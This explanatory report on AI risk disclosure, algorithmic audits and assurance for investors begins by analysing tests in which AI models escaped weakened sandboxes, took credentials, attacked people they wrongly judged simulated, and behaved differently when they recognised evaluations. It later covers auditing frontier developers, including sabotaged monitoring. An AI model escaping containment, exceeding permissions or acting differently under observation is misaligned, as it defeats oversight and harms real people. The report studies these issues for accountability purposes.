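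Nor does 3.1 per cent measure how often the model will escape in practice. Anthropic made this sandbox easier to leave, so a sound one should do better. But a developer runs its models a great many times. If a model had 100 chances like those in the test, with a 3.1 per cent risk each time, the probability of at least one escape would be about 96 per cent. The expected loss depends on three quantities:

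expected loss = number of opportunities × escape rate × average loss per escape

The test estimates only the escape rate, and only for one environment. If Anthropic used Mythos 5.2 in 13 times as many comparable settings as Mythos 5, it could expect slightly more escapes in total. Opening an irrelevant file and taking an administrator's password also count equally toward the percentage, so it does not measure the average loss.

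A better version for investors might read as follows, with invented counts, ratings and decision:

> We ran each model through 1,000 scenarios in a sandbox we had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 31 scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 33 and Mythos 5 in 390. We rated two of the 31 Mythos 5.2 cases as serious and now require a second person to approve any test that uses real credentials. These results do not predict how often a model would leave our normal environments, and the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

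### Why results resist comparison

Two tests of the same model can give very different numbers because they count different things. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 39 per cent of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios and in 21 per cent of AISI's runs (9 out of 43). Anthropic counted any use of outside files or credentials, whereas the AISI figure covers unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The lower figure therefore does not show that AISI's test was easier or its containment better. Comparing two companies is harder still, because each designs its own tests and chooses its own thresholds.

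#### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

A model can suspect a test and still act as it would otherwise, so this doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the results are worthless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more relevant measure. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and scored how strongly the model's awareness of a test was connected to what it did. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the score indicated that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether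 the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the answer. Let *r* be the share of scenarios in which awareness affects the model, *a* the escape rate in those scenarios and *b* the rate in the others. The observed rate is then

3.1% = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

If awareness makes the model behave perfectly, *a* is zero, and the model would escape in 5.4 per cent of the remaining scenarios when *r* is 43 per cent and in 78 per cent when *r* is 96 per cent. If awareness has no effect, the rate is 3.1 per cent throughout. These figures are not estimates of what Mythos 5.2 would do, because neither value of *r* comes from the sandbox test and perfect behaviour under suspicion is an extreme assumption. But the range is so wide that a developer who knows the effect of awareness should report it beside the result.

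Awareness can also make behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes nothing is real.

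Investors should therefore count a failure even if the model thought it was in a simulation, but give a success less weight if the model suspected a test. Experts have not settled how much less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

#### What a pass means

Even a model that does not recognise that it is being tested can pass by luck, or because the testers looked in the wrong place. If AISI had seen no failures in its 43 runs, the true failure rate could still have been almost 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Better prompting or tools may reveal abilities that the testers missed, so OpenAI treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum.

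Searches for past failures have the same weakness. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other incidents as serious. In early August, the statement "our review identified three incidents" would have been accurate even though it understated the number of incidents that had occurred. A company making such a statement should describe how it searched.

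### What California and the EU make developers publish

Frontier developers already have to publish some of this information. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act.

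| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| General framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it every year | Signatories send it to the AI Office and publish a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Report on each new model | Public by the time of release; large developers summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | Full report to the AI Office, with a public summary on the same condition |
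| What developers may withhold | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, with an explanation | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May as both its full framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The document sets out capability tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. OpenAI considers manipulation too new a subject for firm tiers. The company commits to publishing material changes within 30 days.

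The framework covers containment in much less detail. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use. Its clearest reference to sandboxes is one sentence, under the heading of insider threats, stating that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default. The break-in at Hugging Face came less than two months after the framework was published. An investor who had read it carefully would have had little warning of that kind of failure.

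Under SB 53, a large developer can face fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own published framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Whoever is right, the dispute shows how a published framework can create financial risk, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its commitments.

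It is still unsettled how detailed a framework must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls this one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. The state's law relies on developers to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

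### Whether a filing could refer to these documents

A company can mention its framework or a system card in a 10-K and tell readers where to find it, which avoids repeating hundreds of pages. But companies often state that material on their website is not part of the filing, and the executives' certification then does not cover it. To make the document part of the filing, a company has to incorporate it by reference, which in practice means filing a copy with the SEC. Few lawyers would accept that for a long technical document full of provisional judgements.

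Keeping a document out of the filing doesn't remove all legal risk. The denials in *Basic* were ordinary public statements, and shareholders could still sue over them. A developer that overstates its test results in a system card could mislead investors even if its 10-K never mentions the card.

Technical documents also change more often than filings. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected it on 11 June, fixing errors that included the wrong model name on several charts. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and can skip an update if it plans to release a stronger model within a month. A company should therefore give the date and version of any document its filing cites and save a copy, because investors may later find different text at the same address.

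The best filing would probably state briefly what the developer tested, the worst result, the decision that followed and the likely effect on the business, with a dated reference to the technical document. A reference alone isn't enough, because SB 53 and the EU code concern catastrophic or systemic harm, so a developer can satisfy both without mentioning that a failed test delayed its main product by a quarter.

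### Companies that buy their models

A retailer or a bank that buys a model needs to test it on the job it will do, because suppliers' safety results may not fully predict how a model behaves in a buyer's own systems, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns. The buyer doesn't need to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, since the supplier is in a better position to do that.

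Deployment controls are the most important subject for these companies. Investors would want to know what the system may do without a person's approval, which customers it serves and who can switch it off. Containment is only a matter of permissions, meaning which databases, payment systems and outside websites the system can reach in trials and in normal use. A company needs to disclose these permissions if its agent can move customers' money, but not if the agent can only read a list of opening hours.

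For a bank whose customer-service assistant runs on a purchased model, an adequate disclosure could be this short:

> Before launch, our staff put 2,000 past customer questions to the assistant. It gave wrong information about fees in 14 cases (0.7 per cent), below our limit of 1 per cent. It can refund up to $50 but cannot open accounts or transfer money. We repeat the test whenever our supplier updates the model. After the second update in 2026 the error rate rose to 1.6 per cent, and we suspended the assistant for nine days.

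The bank has disclosed its threshold, two results, the limits on the assistant and a decision that had a downside for the bank. It has left out the supplier's test scores and the test questions, which would help customers trick the assistant into paying refunds. A company that uses AI only to draft internal emails could reasonably leave out the whole paragraph.

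## Algorithmic audits

The bank in the last example tested its own assistant, so its investors have to rely on the bank for the error rates. In an algorithmic audit, someone, usually from outside the company, examines an automated system's behaviour, data or management against stated criteria. New York City requires audits of some hiring tools, and the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Both laws require companies to publish results, and researchers have now read enough of them to judge how useful they are.

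### What an auditor examines

The word "audit" covers very different amounts of work. With a tool that screens job applicants, an auditor could examine any of four things:

| Object | Typical question | Access needed | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the tool reject some groups more often than others? | Records of its decisions and of applicants' sex, race or age | Why the groups differ |
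| Data | Did the tool learn from biased hiring decisions? | The training data | How the finished tool treats new applicants |
| Code | Does the tool use a forbidden criterion, such as race? | The program and the weight it gives each variable | Neutral-looking variables that stand in for race |
| Management process | Does anyone check the tool and correct its faults? | Policies, records and staff | Whether the checks work |

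Yoo (2024) explains in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that reading a system's code reveals little by itself. Bias may come from the training data, as in a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after it reproduced the gender bias in the company's past hiring. A developer may also include a forbidden variable on purpose to correct for biased data, so its presence is not always a fault. Yoo recommends also disclosing the training data and pre-release tests, and evaluating the system after release, because some faults appear only in real use.

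The result also depends on the criteria. A tool can meet the company's own policy and still break discrimination law.

Unlike internal testing, an audit is independent and uses fixed criteria. In internal testing, staff choose what to look for and can change their minds partway through. Safety tests of frontier models are usually even more exploratory, because the testers want to find out what the model can do.

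A financial audit covers a company's accounts as a whole, while an algorithmic audit may cover one version of one tool and one type of harm. Financial auditors also work to standards that the profession has developed over decades. Zornetta (2026) points out in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that platform auditors had no such standards when they began, and that platforms used different formats and metrics. Some algorithmic audits end in a formal assurance conclusion, but others only report figures. An investor who reads that a company's AI "has been audited" could easily assume that the audit was much more like a financial audit than it was.

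### A worked impact ratio

Audits of hiring tools mostly rely on one statistic, the impact ratio. If a tool screens 500 men and 500 women, and advances 200 of the men and 140 of the women, the calculation is:

- selection rate for men: 200 ÷ 500 = 40%
- selection rate for women: 140 ÷ 500 = 28%
- impact ratio for women: 28% ÷ 40% = 0.70

US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, so a ratio of 0.70 is a reason to investigate, and a tool with a ratio of 0.81 could still be discriminatory. The tool in this example would have had to advance 160 women, 20 more than it did, to reach 0.80.

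The ratio does not measure validity, which is whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A lottery that advanced 34 per cent of all applicants would score close to 1.0 but be useless to the employer. A tool that checks for a nursing licence might score badly because fewer men hold one, even though a hospital has to check.

The ratio also does not show how many people it is based on. If the tool had screened only 25 men and 25 women and advanced ten men and seven women, the ratio would again be 0.70, but advancing one more woman would have raised it to 0.80. With samples that small, a tool that treated men and women identically would produce a gap at least this large about 45 per cent of the time. With 500 people in each group, it would do so less than 0.01 per cent of the time.

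The choice of groups can hide the people worst affected. Half of the 500 women might be under 40 and half older, with the tool advancing 100 of the younger women and 40 of the older ones. The younger women's rate is then 40 per cent, the same as the men's, while the older women's is 16 per cent, a ratio of 0.40 to the men's rate. An auditor who compares only men and women would report a ratio of 0.70 and miss the gap between younger and older women.

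Applicants can also decline to state their sex. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculate how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belongs to one group. If another 100 applicants, all women, had left the question blank and been rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 140 ÷ 600, or 23.3 per cent, and the ratio to 0.58. If the tool had advanced all 100, the ratio would be 1.00. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor who reports 0.70 without mentioning the missing applicants makes the figure look more precise than it is.

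### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in New York City. They must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They must also post a summary online and tell candidates that they use the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

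#### Who publishes

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for these documents in late 2023 as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates across 391 employers. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

The data do not show that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One company may therefore need an audit when another using identical software does not. An employer that gives the software's score and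 an interview equal weight, and never lets the score overrule the interviewer, could decide that it is exempt.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer with no posted audit might not use a tool, might consider itself exempt, might not have heard of the law, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders, including investors who check the company's website, can't tell which. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study can measure how many employers visibly complied, but nobody knows how many were required to.

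Employers also have a reason to publish only good results. A low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case, which may cost far more than the fine for not posting. That fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors said some of their clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it.

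#### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This may be consistent with the earlier finding that nine out of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, so a few low ones could have affected a large share of the reports. The later sample was also much bigger.

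The larger study found serious problems with the data:

- **Missing applicants.** In 83 per cent of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Where the audits gave the number, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure was 28 per cent if the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest.
- **Other companies' applicants.** The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. A company can post an audit that contains few of its own applicants, or none.
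- **Invented applicants.** If there are too few real decisions, auditors may use test data, and 16 per cent of the reports did. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, which reveals nothing about the tool.
- **The wrong cut-off.** For tools that score applicants, the audit measures how many in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could have a much larger disparity there.

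Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. The small-sample problem is a good reason for this rule, but the rule often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

#### How the city enforces the law

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same material.

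The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The interviews and demonstrations could matter more than a closer reading of posted audits, because only an investigator who sees how an employer uses a tool can challenge the employer's claim to be exempt. DLA Piper and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* both advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, though law firms and audit firms sell help with that preparation.

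### The EU's platform audits

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission an independent audit every year. The auditor assesses whether the company complies with the act, including its duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. According to Zornetta, the company pays for the audit and must give the auditor access to the necessary data and premises. The act also prohibits conflicts of interest and limits how long an auditor can work for the same platform.

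Companies published the first 19 audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) at the end of 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it is partly assessing its own work.

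| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

One failed obligation is generally enough for a negative overall opinion, so nearly every service receives one despite passing most of its obligations. A service with 50 obligations and a 6 per cent chance of failing each would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one. The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish a careless platform from a careful one with a single late notice.

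The percentages for individual obligations can also be misleading because they exclude cases in which the auditor reached no conclusion. A platform can therefore look better if its auditor reaches no conclusion on the most doubtful obligations. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions in the first round to the highest share of negative opinions of any service in the second. But its auditor gave opinions on whole articles of the act, and KPMG applied each opinion to every obligation in that article, which may exaggerate the change.

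#### Whose criteria

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) objects that most auditors did not decide what the law requires. For Facebook, EY copied the text of each provision as its criterion and, where the text was vague, added the company's own definition. The Digital Services Act (DSA), for example, requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook defined this as at least seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Such an audit can confirm that a platform follows its own rules, but not that those rules satisfy the law.

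Holznagel quotes EY's report on YouTube, in which EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on how the platform's algorithmic systems were designed, operated and monitored. Reports by KPMG and Deloitte contained similar statements. Recommendation algorithms are a main source of the risks the act is meant to reduce, so a reader could assume that the auditors had examined them in depth.

Many auditors also gave no opinion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. EY skipped 14 such provisions for Facebook, saying the Commission might have evidence that EY had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The caution is understandable, but it leaves outsiders without an auditor's opinion on the subjects where they most need one.

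#### The platform that changed its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did give opinions on matters under investigation. It was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on how a platform managed systemic risk. Holznagel acknowledges that X may simply have complied less well than the other platforms. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. All its other opinions on individual obligations were positive, some with comments.

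Changing auditors is legal, and some EU rules for other audits require it periodically. An investor would still want to know that a company had replaced an auditor that criticised it with one that withheld judgement on the same subjects. In US financial reporting, a listed company has to file an 8-K when it changes its auditor, but no such rule covers algorithm auditors.

A critical audit may also fail to change a company's conduct. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the third round, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the company's reasons and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

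These audits will soon directly affect AI developers. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the additional duties apply from the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's auditor will face the same choice between interpreting the law and adopting the company's definitions.

### What to report about an audit

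A company that mentions an audit in its annual report should give enough detail for readers to see these problems. The examples below use the hiring tool from the worked calculation, but the other details are invented.

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 3 of our screening tool, used for all sales jobs | In 62% of the New York audits, readers could not identify the job |
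| Date | Decisions from January to June 2026, audited in September | An auditor may reuse old data, or the tool may have changed since |
| Criteria | Impact ratios by sex and age, with a benchmark of 0.80 set in advance | Companies may supply their own definitions |
| Access | Records of all 1,100 decisions, but not the code; sex unknown for 100 applicants | The auditor can judge only what the company provides |
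| Findings | 0.70 for women overall, 0.40 for women aged 40 and over | "Passed" or "failed" hides the size of the problem and who bears it |
| Remedy | We stopped using the tool for sales jobs in October and will repeat the audit in March | A company may publish a finding and reject the recommendation |
| Who paid | We chose and paid the auditor, who replaced another firm this year | The auditor may want to keep the client |

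A filing can cover all of this in one paragraph that refers to the full audit. A retailer that uses the tool for a few dozen jobs could reasonably leave it out, but the tool's vendor probably could not, because its customers may leave or sue. A vendor that cites a favourable audit and omits an unfavourable one of the same product also risks telling investors a half-truth.

### Whether published audits mislead

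Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a system look safer or fairer than the evidence justifies. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. An auditor of another tool used only test data and marked every result green on a dashboard. Another auditor awarded passes even where most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had given a failing result. Such an audit can be worse than none if it stops investors or customers from asking questions.

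Defenders of algorithmic audits can reply that weak audits are the problem, and that standard criteria and proper access would fix them. Financial auditing has both, and investors rely on it.

New York and the EU have each tried roughly half of this remedy. New York has a standard formula, but employers usually rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the vendor's training data. The EU gives auditors broad access but has no settled criteria. The defenders may be right about much of the problem, since neither case shows what would happen if auditors had both settled criteria and broad access.

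The New York evidence suggests that auditors' use of a formula needs close supervision. The law defines the impact ratio by comparison with the most-selected group, so no ratio should be higher than 1. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was higher than 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. Even a correctly calculated ratio would not show whether the tool picks good employees or how it treats older women. A familiar standard could make readers more confident in an audit even though it covers no more than before.

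Even with better criteria and access, the company would still choose its auditor and, in New York, largely control whether anyone sees the result. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found false data from both regulated companies and their third-party auditors. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. This would stop employers from quietly replacing or removing old results. It would not catch an employer that wrongly considers itself exempt, so the law would also need to define more clearly which tools it covers.

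The critics are right that "independently audited" deserves little weight by itself, but publishing less would make the problem worse. Researchers discovered the missing applicants and the random scores because employers had posted their audits, and the public learned of Facebook's seven-infringement threshold from an audit report. Until audit criteria and auditors' access improve, investors should treat an audit that discloses neither its criteria nor the auditor's access as the company's own claim about its system.

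## Assurance of AI disclosures

Accountants check claims outside the financial statements through assurance engagements, in which an independent practitioner examines a company's claim and gives a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. The practitioner must generally refuse the work if there are no suitable criteria for judging the claim, which rules out assurance for much of what companies now write about AI.

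### How assurance works

Every assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, such as a listed company, answers for the matter in question and normally makes the claim. The practitioner, usually an accountant, gathers evidence and tests the claim against criteria. The intended users, such as investors, receive a written conclusion. The main international standard, the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), covers engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial information. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. US accountants follow similar standards of their own.)

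Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the claim. In an example from the IAASB, one company might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. A chatbot that settles complaints quickly but drives customers away would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Readers can't interpret the result unless they know which measure the company used, so the criteria must be available to them. The criteria must also have five characteristics. The definitions below follow guidance from ICAEW, an accountancy body in England and Wales, and the examples are invented.

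| Characteristic | Meaning | AI criterion that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Helps users make decisions | Hours that staff spent on testing, whatever they found |
| Completeness | Omits nothing that could change the conclusion | Accuracy in English only, when half the customers write in Spanish |
| Reliability | Lets similarly qualified practitioners reach reasonably consistent results | "Testers were comfortable with the answers" |
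| Neutrality | Leads to conclusions free from bias | A pass mark chosen after the company saw the score |
| Understandability | Leads to clear conclusions | A "safety index" with no explanation of its scale |

The practitioner gives either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on whether the claim is materially correct. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only whether anything suggested that the claim was materially wrong.

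Suppose a bank claims it retested its customer-service assistant after every update in 2026. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner might compare the supplier's full list of updates with the test logs, rerun some tests and write, "In our opinion, the bank retested the assistant after every update." For limited assurance, the practitioner might interview the manager, read a few logs and write, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the bank's statement is materially wrong."

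Limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial to just below reasonable assurance, so the assurance report has to summarise the work the practitioner did. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a company that lacks suitable criteria can't get around the problem by choosing the lower level.

### Three claims about AI

These rules lead to very different results for three claims that a company might make.

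| | "Our board reviews AI risk quarterly" | "The model passed our safety tests" | "Our AI is safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A definition of "review" | A published test protocol | None that are suitable |
| Evidence | Minutes, board papers, interviews | Logs, repeat tests, proof of which version the company tested | No amount would settle it |
| Highest possible assurance | Reasonable | Reasonable, for that version and protocol | None |
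| Still unknown | Whether the directors understood what they read | Whether the tests would have found the danger | Everything the word "safe" might cover |

The first claim is an ordinary subject for assurance. The IAASB gives as an example a statement that a company's governance structure conformed with stated criteria. The company still has to define "review". If the directors received a paper on AI in the third quarter but postponed the discussion, the claim is true only if receiving a report counts as a review. Once the company has defined the term, the practitioner can check all four quarters without sampling.

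A claim that a model passed a safety test depends on how the developer set the limit and how many times it ran the test. Suppose a developer sends its model 1,000 dangerous requests, 200 in each of five categories, and the model complies with eight. Its failure rate is 0.8 per cent, so it passes if the limit is 1 per cent overall. But six of the eight failures concern biology, where the rate is 3 per cent, so the model fails if the limit applies to each category. Either limit could be reasonable, but a developer that chooses between them after seeing the results can almost always report a pass. Repeated testing also makes a pass easier to report, because a model with an even chance of passing one run has an 87.5 per cent chance of passing at least one of three.

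The developer therefore has to fix the model version, safeguards, scoring, pass mark and number of runs in advance, and publish them. It can keep the dangerous requests confidential but show them to the practitioner. Even then, a repeat test may not match the original. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that models adapt their behaviour to whoever they believe is asking. The models were more cautious when they believed the user was an AI company employee, though the effects were small on average.

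The third claim fails because "safe" does not specify which harms count, how likely they are allowed to be, who is using the system or how long the claim should hold. The company could supply its own definition, such as "no customer has reported an injury", but that would omit most of what a reader understands by safety. Limited assurance would not help. However, the practitioner can examine one aspect that has suitable criteria, and may need to state that the report does not cover the rest. A company that wants assurance should therefore replace "our AI is safe" with narrower statements and not print the practitioner's report beside the original claim.

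### What the financial auditor adds

The independent accountant's opinion in most annual reports does not cover the AI statements, though readers may assume it does. PCAOB's *AS 2710 ARM Amendment* limits the US auditor's responsibility to the financial information, so the auditor reads the rest of the report only for inconsistencies with that information.

PCAOB's *AI 20* (here "AI" stands for auditing interpretation) applies this rule to management's statements that its internal financial controls work. Readers could easily misunderstand such a statement in a document that also mentions the auditor. Unless the company has hired the auditor to examine those controls, the auditor only reads the statement and compares it with the accounts. The auditor gives no more scrutiny to a developer's description of its safety controls, which have much less to do with the accounts.

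The international rules are clearer for readers. FM magazine's *Revised IAASB standard increases auditors’ involvement with “other information”* reports that auditors must explain their duties over this material and state that their opinion does not cover it. The standard, ISA 720, also requires auditors to compare the material with what they learned during the audit. Auditors normally read board minutes, so one who found no mention of AI in a year of minutes would have grounds to challenge the claim about quarterly reviews. But this check is a by-product of the audit, and auditors are unlikely to come across safety test logs in the same way.

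### What management must control

US law also requires management to have procedures that make its reports reliable. Internal control over financial reporting covers the accounts, so it applies to an AI system that produces accounting figures, such as a bank's estimate of loan losses. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025) quotes an SEC accountant's advice that companies should assess the risks of such systems and be able to retrace an algorithm's steps. These controls do not cover a chatbot's safety or a model's containment.

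Disclosure controls are broader than internal control over financial reporting. They are the procedures for getting information that a company must disclose to senior management in time for a decision, and then into the filing. Management must evaluate them every quarter, and the company must publish the chief executive's and chief financial officer's conclusion on whether they work. No auditor has to confirm that conclusion.

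A cybersecurity case shows how these controls can fail. In 2019 a journalist told First American Financial, a US title insurer, that its software was exposing millions of customers' documents. The company issued a public statement and filed an 8-K. Its security staff had found the flaw months earlier and had not fixed it, but nobody had told the executives responsible for these disclosures. In 2021 the SEC fined the company $487,616 for inadequate disclosure controls. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake if its testers record a sandbox escape in an engineering system that the lawyers drafting the 10-K never see.

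Disclosure controls cover information that a company has to disclose, but no disclosure item specifically requires AI safety test results. A failed test would still be covered if the company needed to disclose it to keep another statement from being misleading. In practice, any company that describes its testing to investors needs a way to get bad results to the people who write the description.

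### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

A company can also hire an outside body to certify its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures that a company uses to manage its AI. The standard requires the company to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, select controls and justify any that it leaves out, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

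The standard does not set a maximum error rate or list dangerous abilities that a model must lack. If one insurer accepts a 1 per cent error rate in AI claims assessment and another accepts 5 per cent, both can obtain the certificate, provided they have assessed the risk, recorded the decision and followed their procedures. The company also chooses the scope, so a certificate may cover only one product or department.

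In January 2025 Anthropic announced that the assurance firm Schellman had certified its management system. By the following summer, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents do not make the certificate false, because a certifier checks whether procedures exist and operate, usually from samples, and does not guarantee the configuration of every test. But "our AI is certified" would be a misleading summary. A company should name the standard, the certifier and the parts of the business covered, and describe the certificate as evidence about its management.

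### Proposals for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes audits that would examine a frontier developer's models as well as its management. Outsiders with access to confidential information would verify the developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

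| Level | Access | Duration and estimated cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | No evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; differences between documents and practice |
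| AAL-2 | Some access to models' internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | The developer's test results are reproducible and it followed its release rule | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3 | Full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
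| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The developer kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

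The label for AAL-1, "limited assurance", is also an accounting term, and readers may confuse the two. The AALs mainly describe how much of a company the auditor can see and whether the company could deceive the auditor. An auditor with complete access would still need criteria, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for frontier AI.

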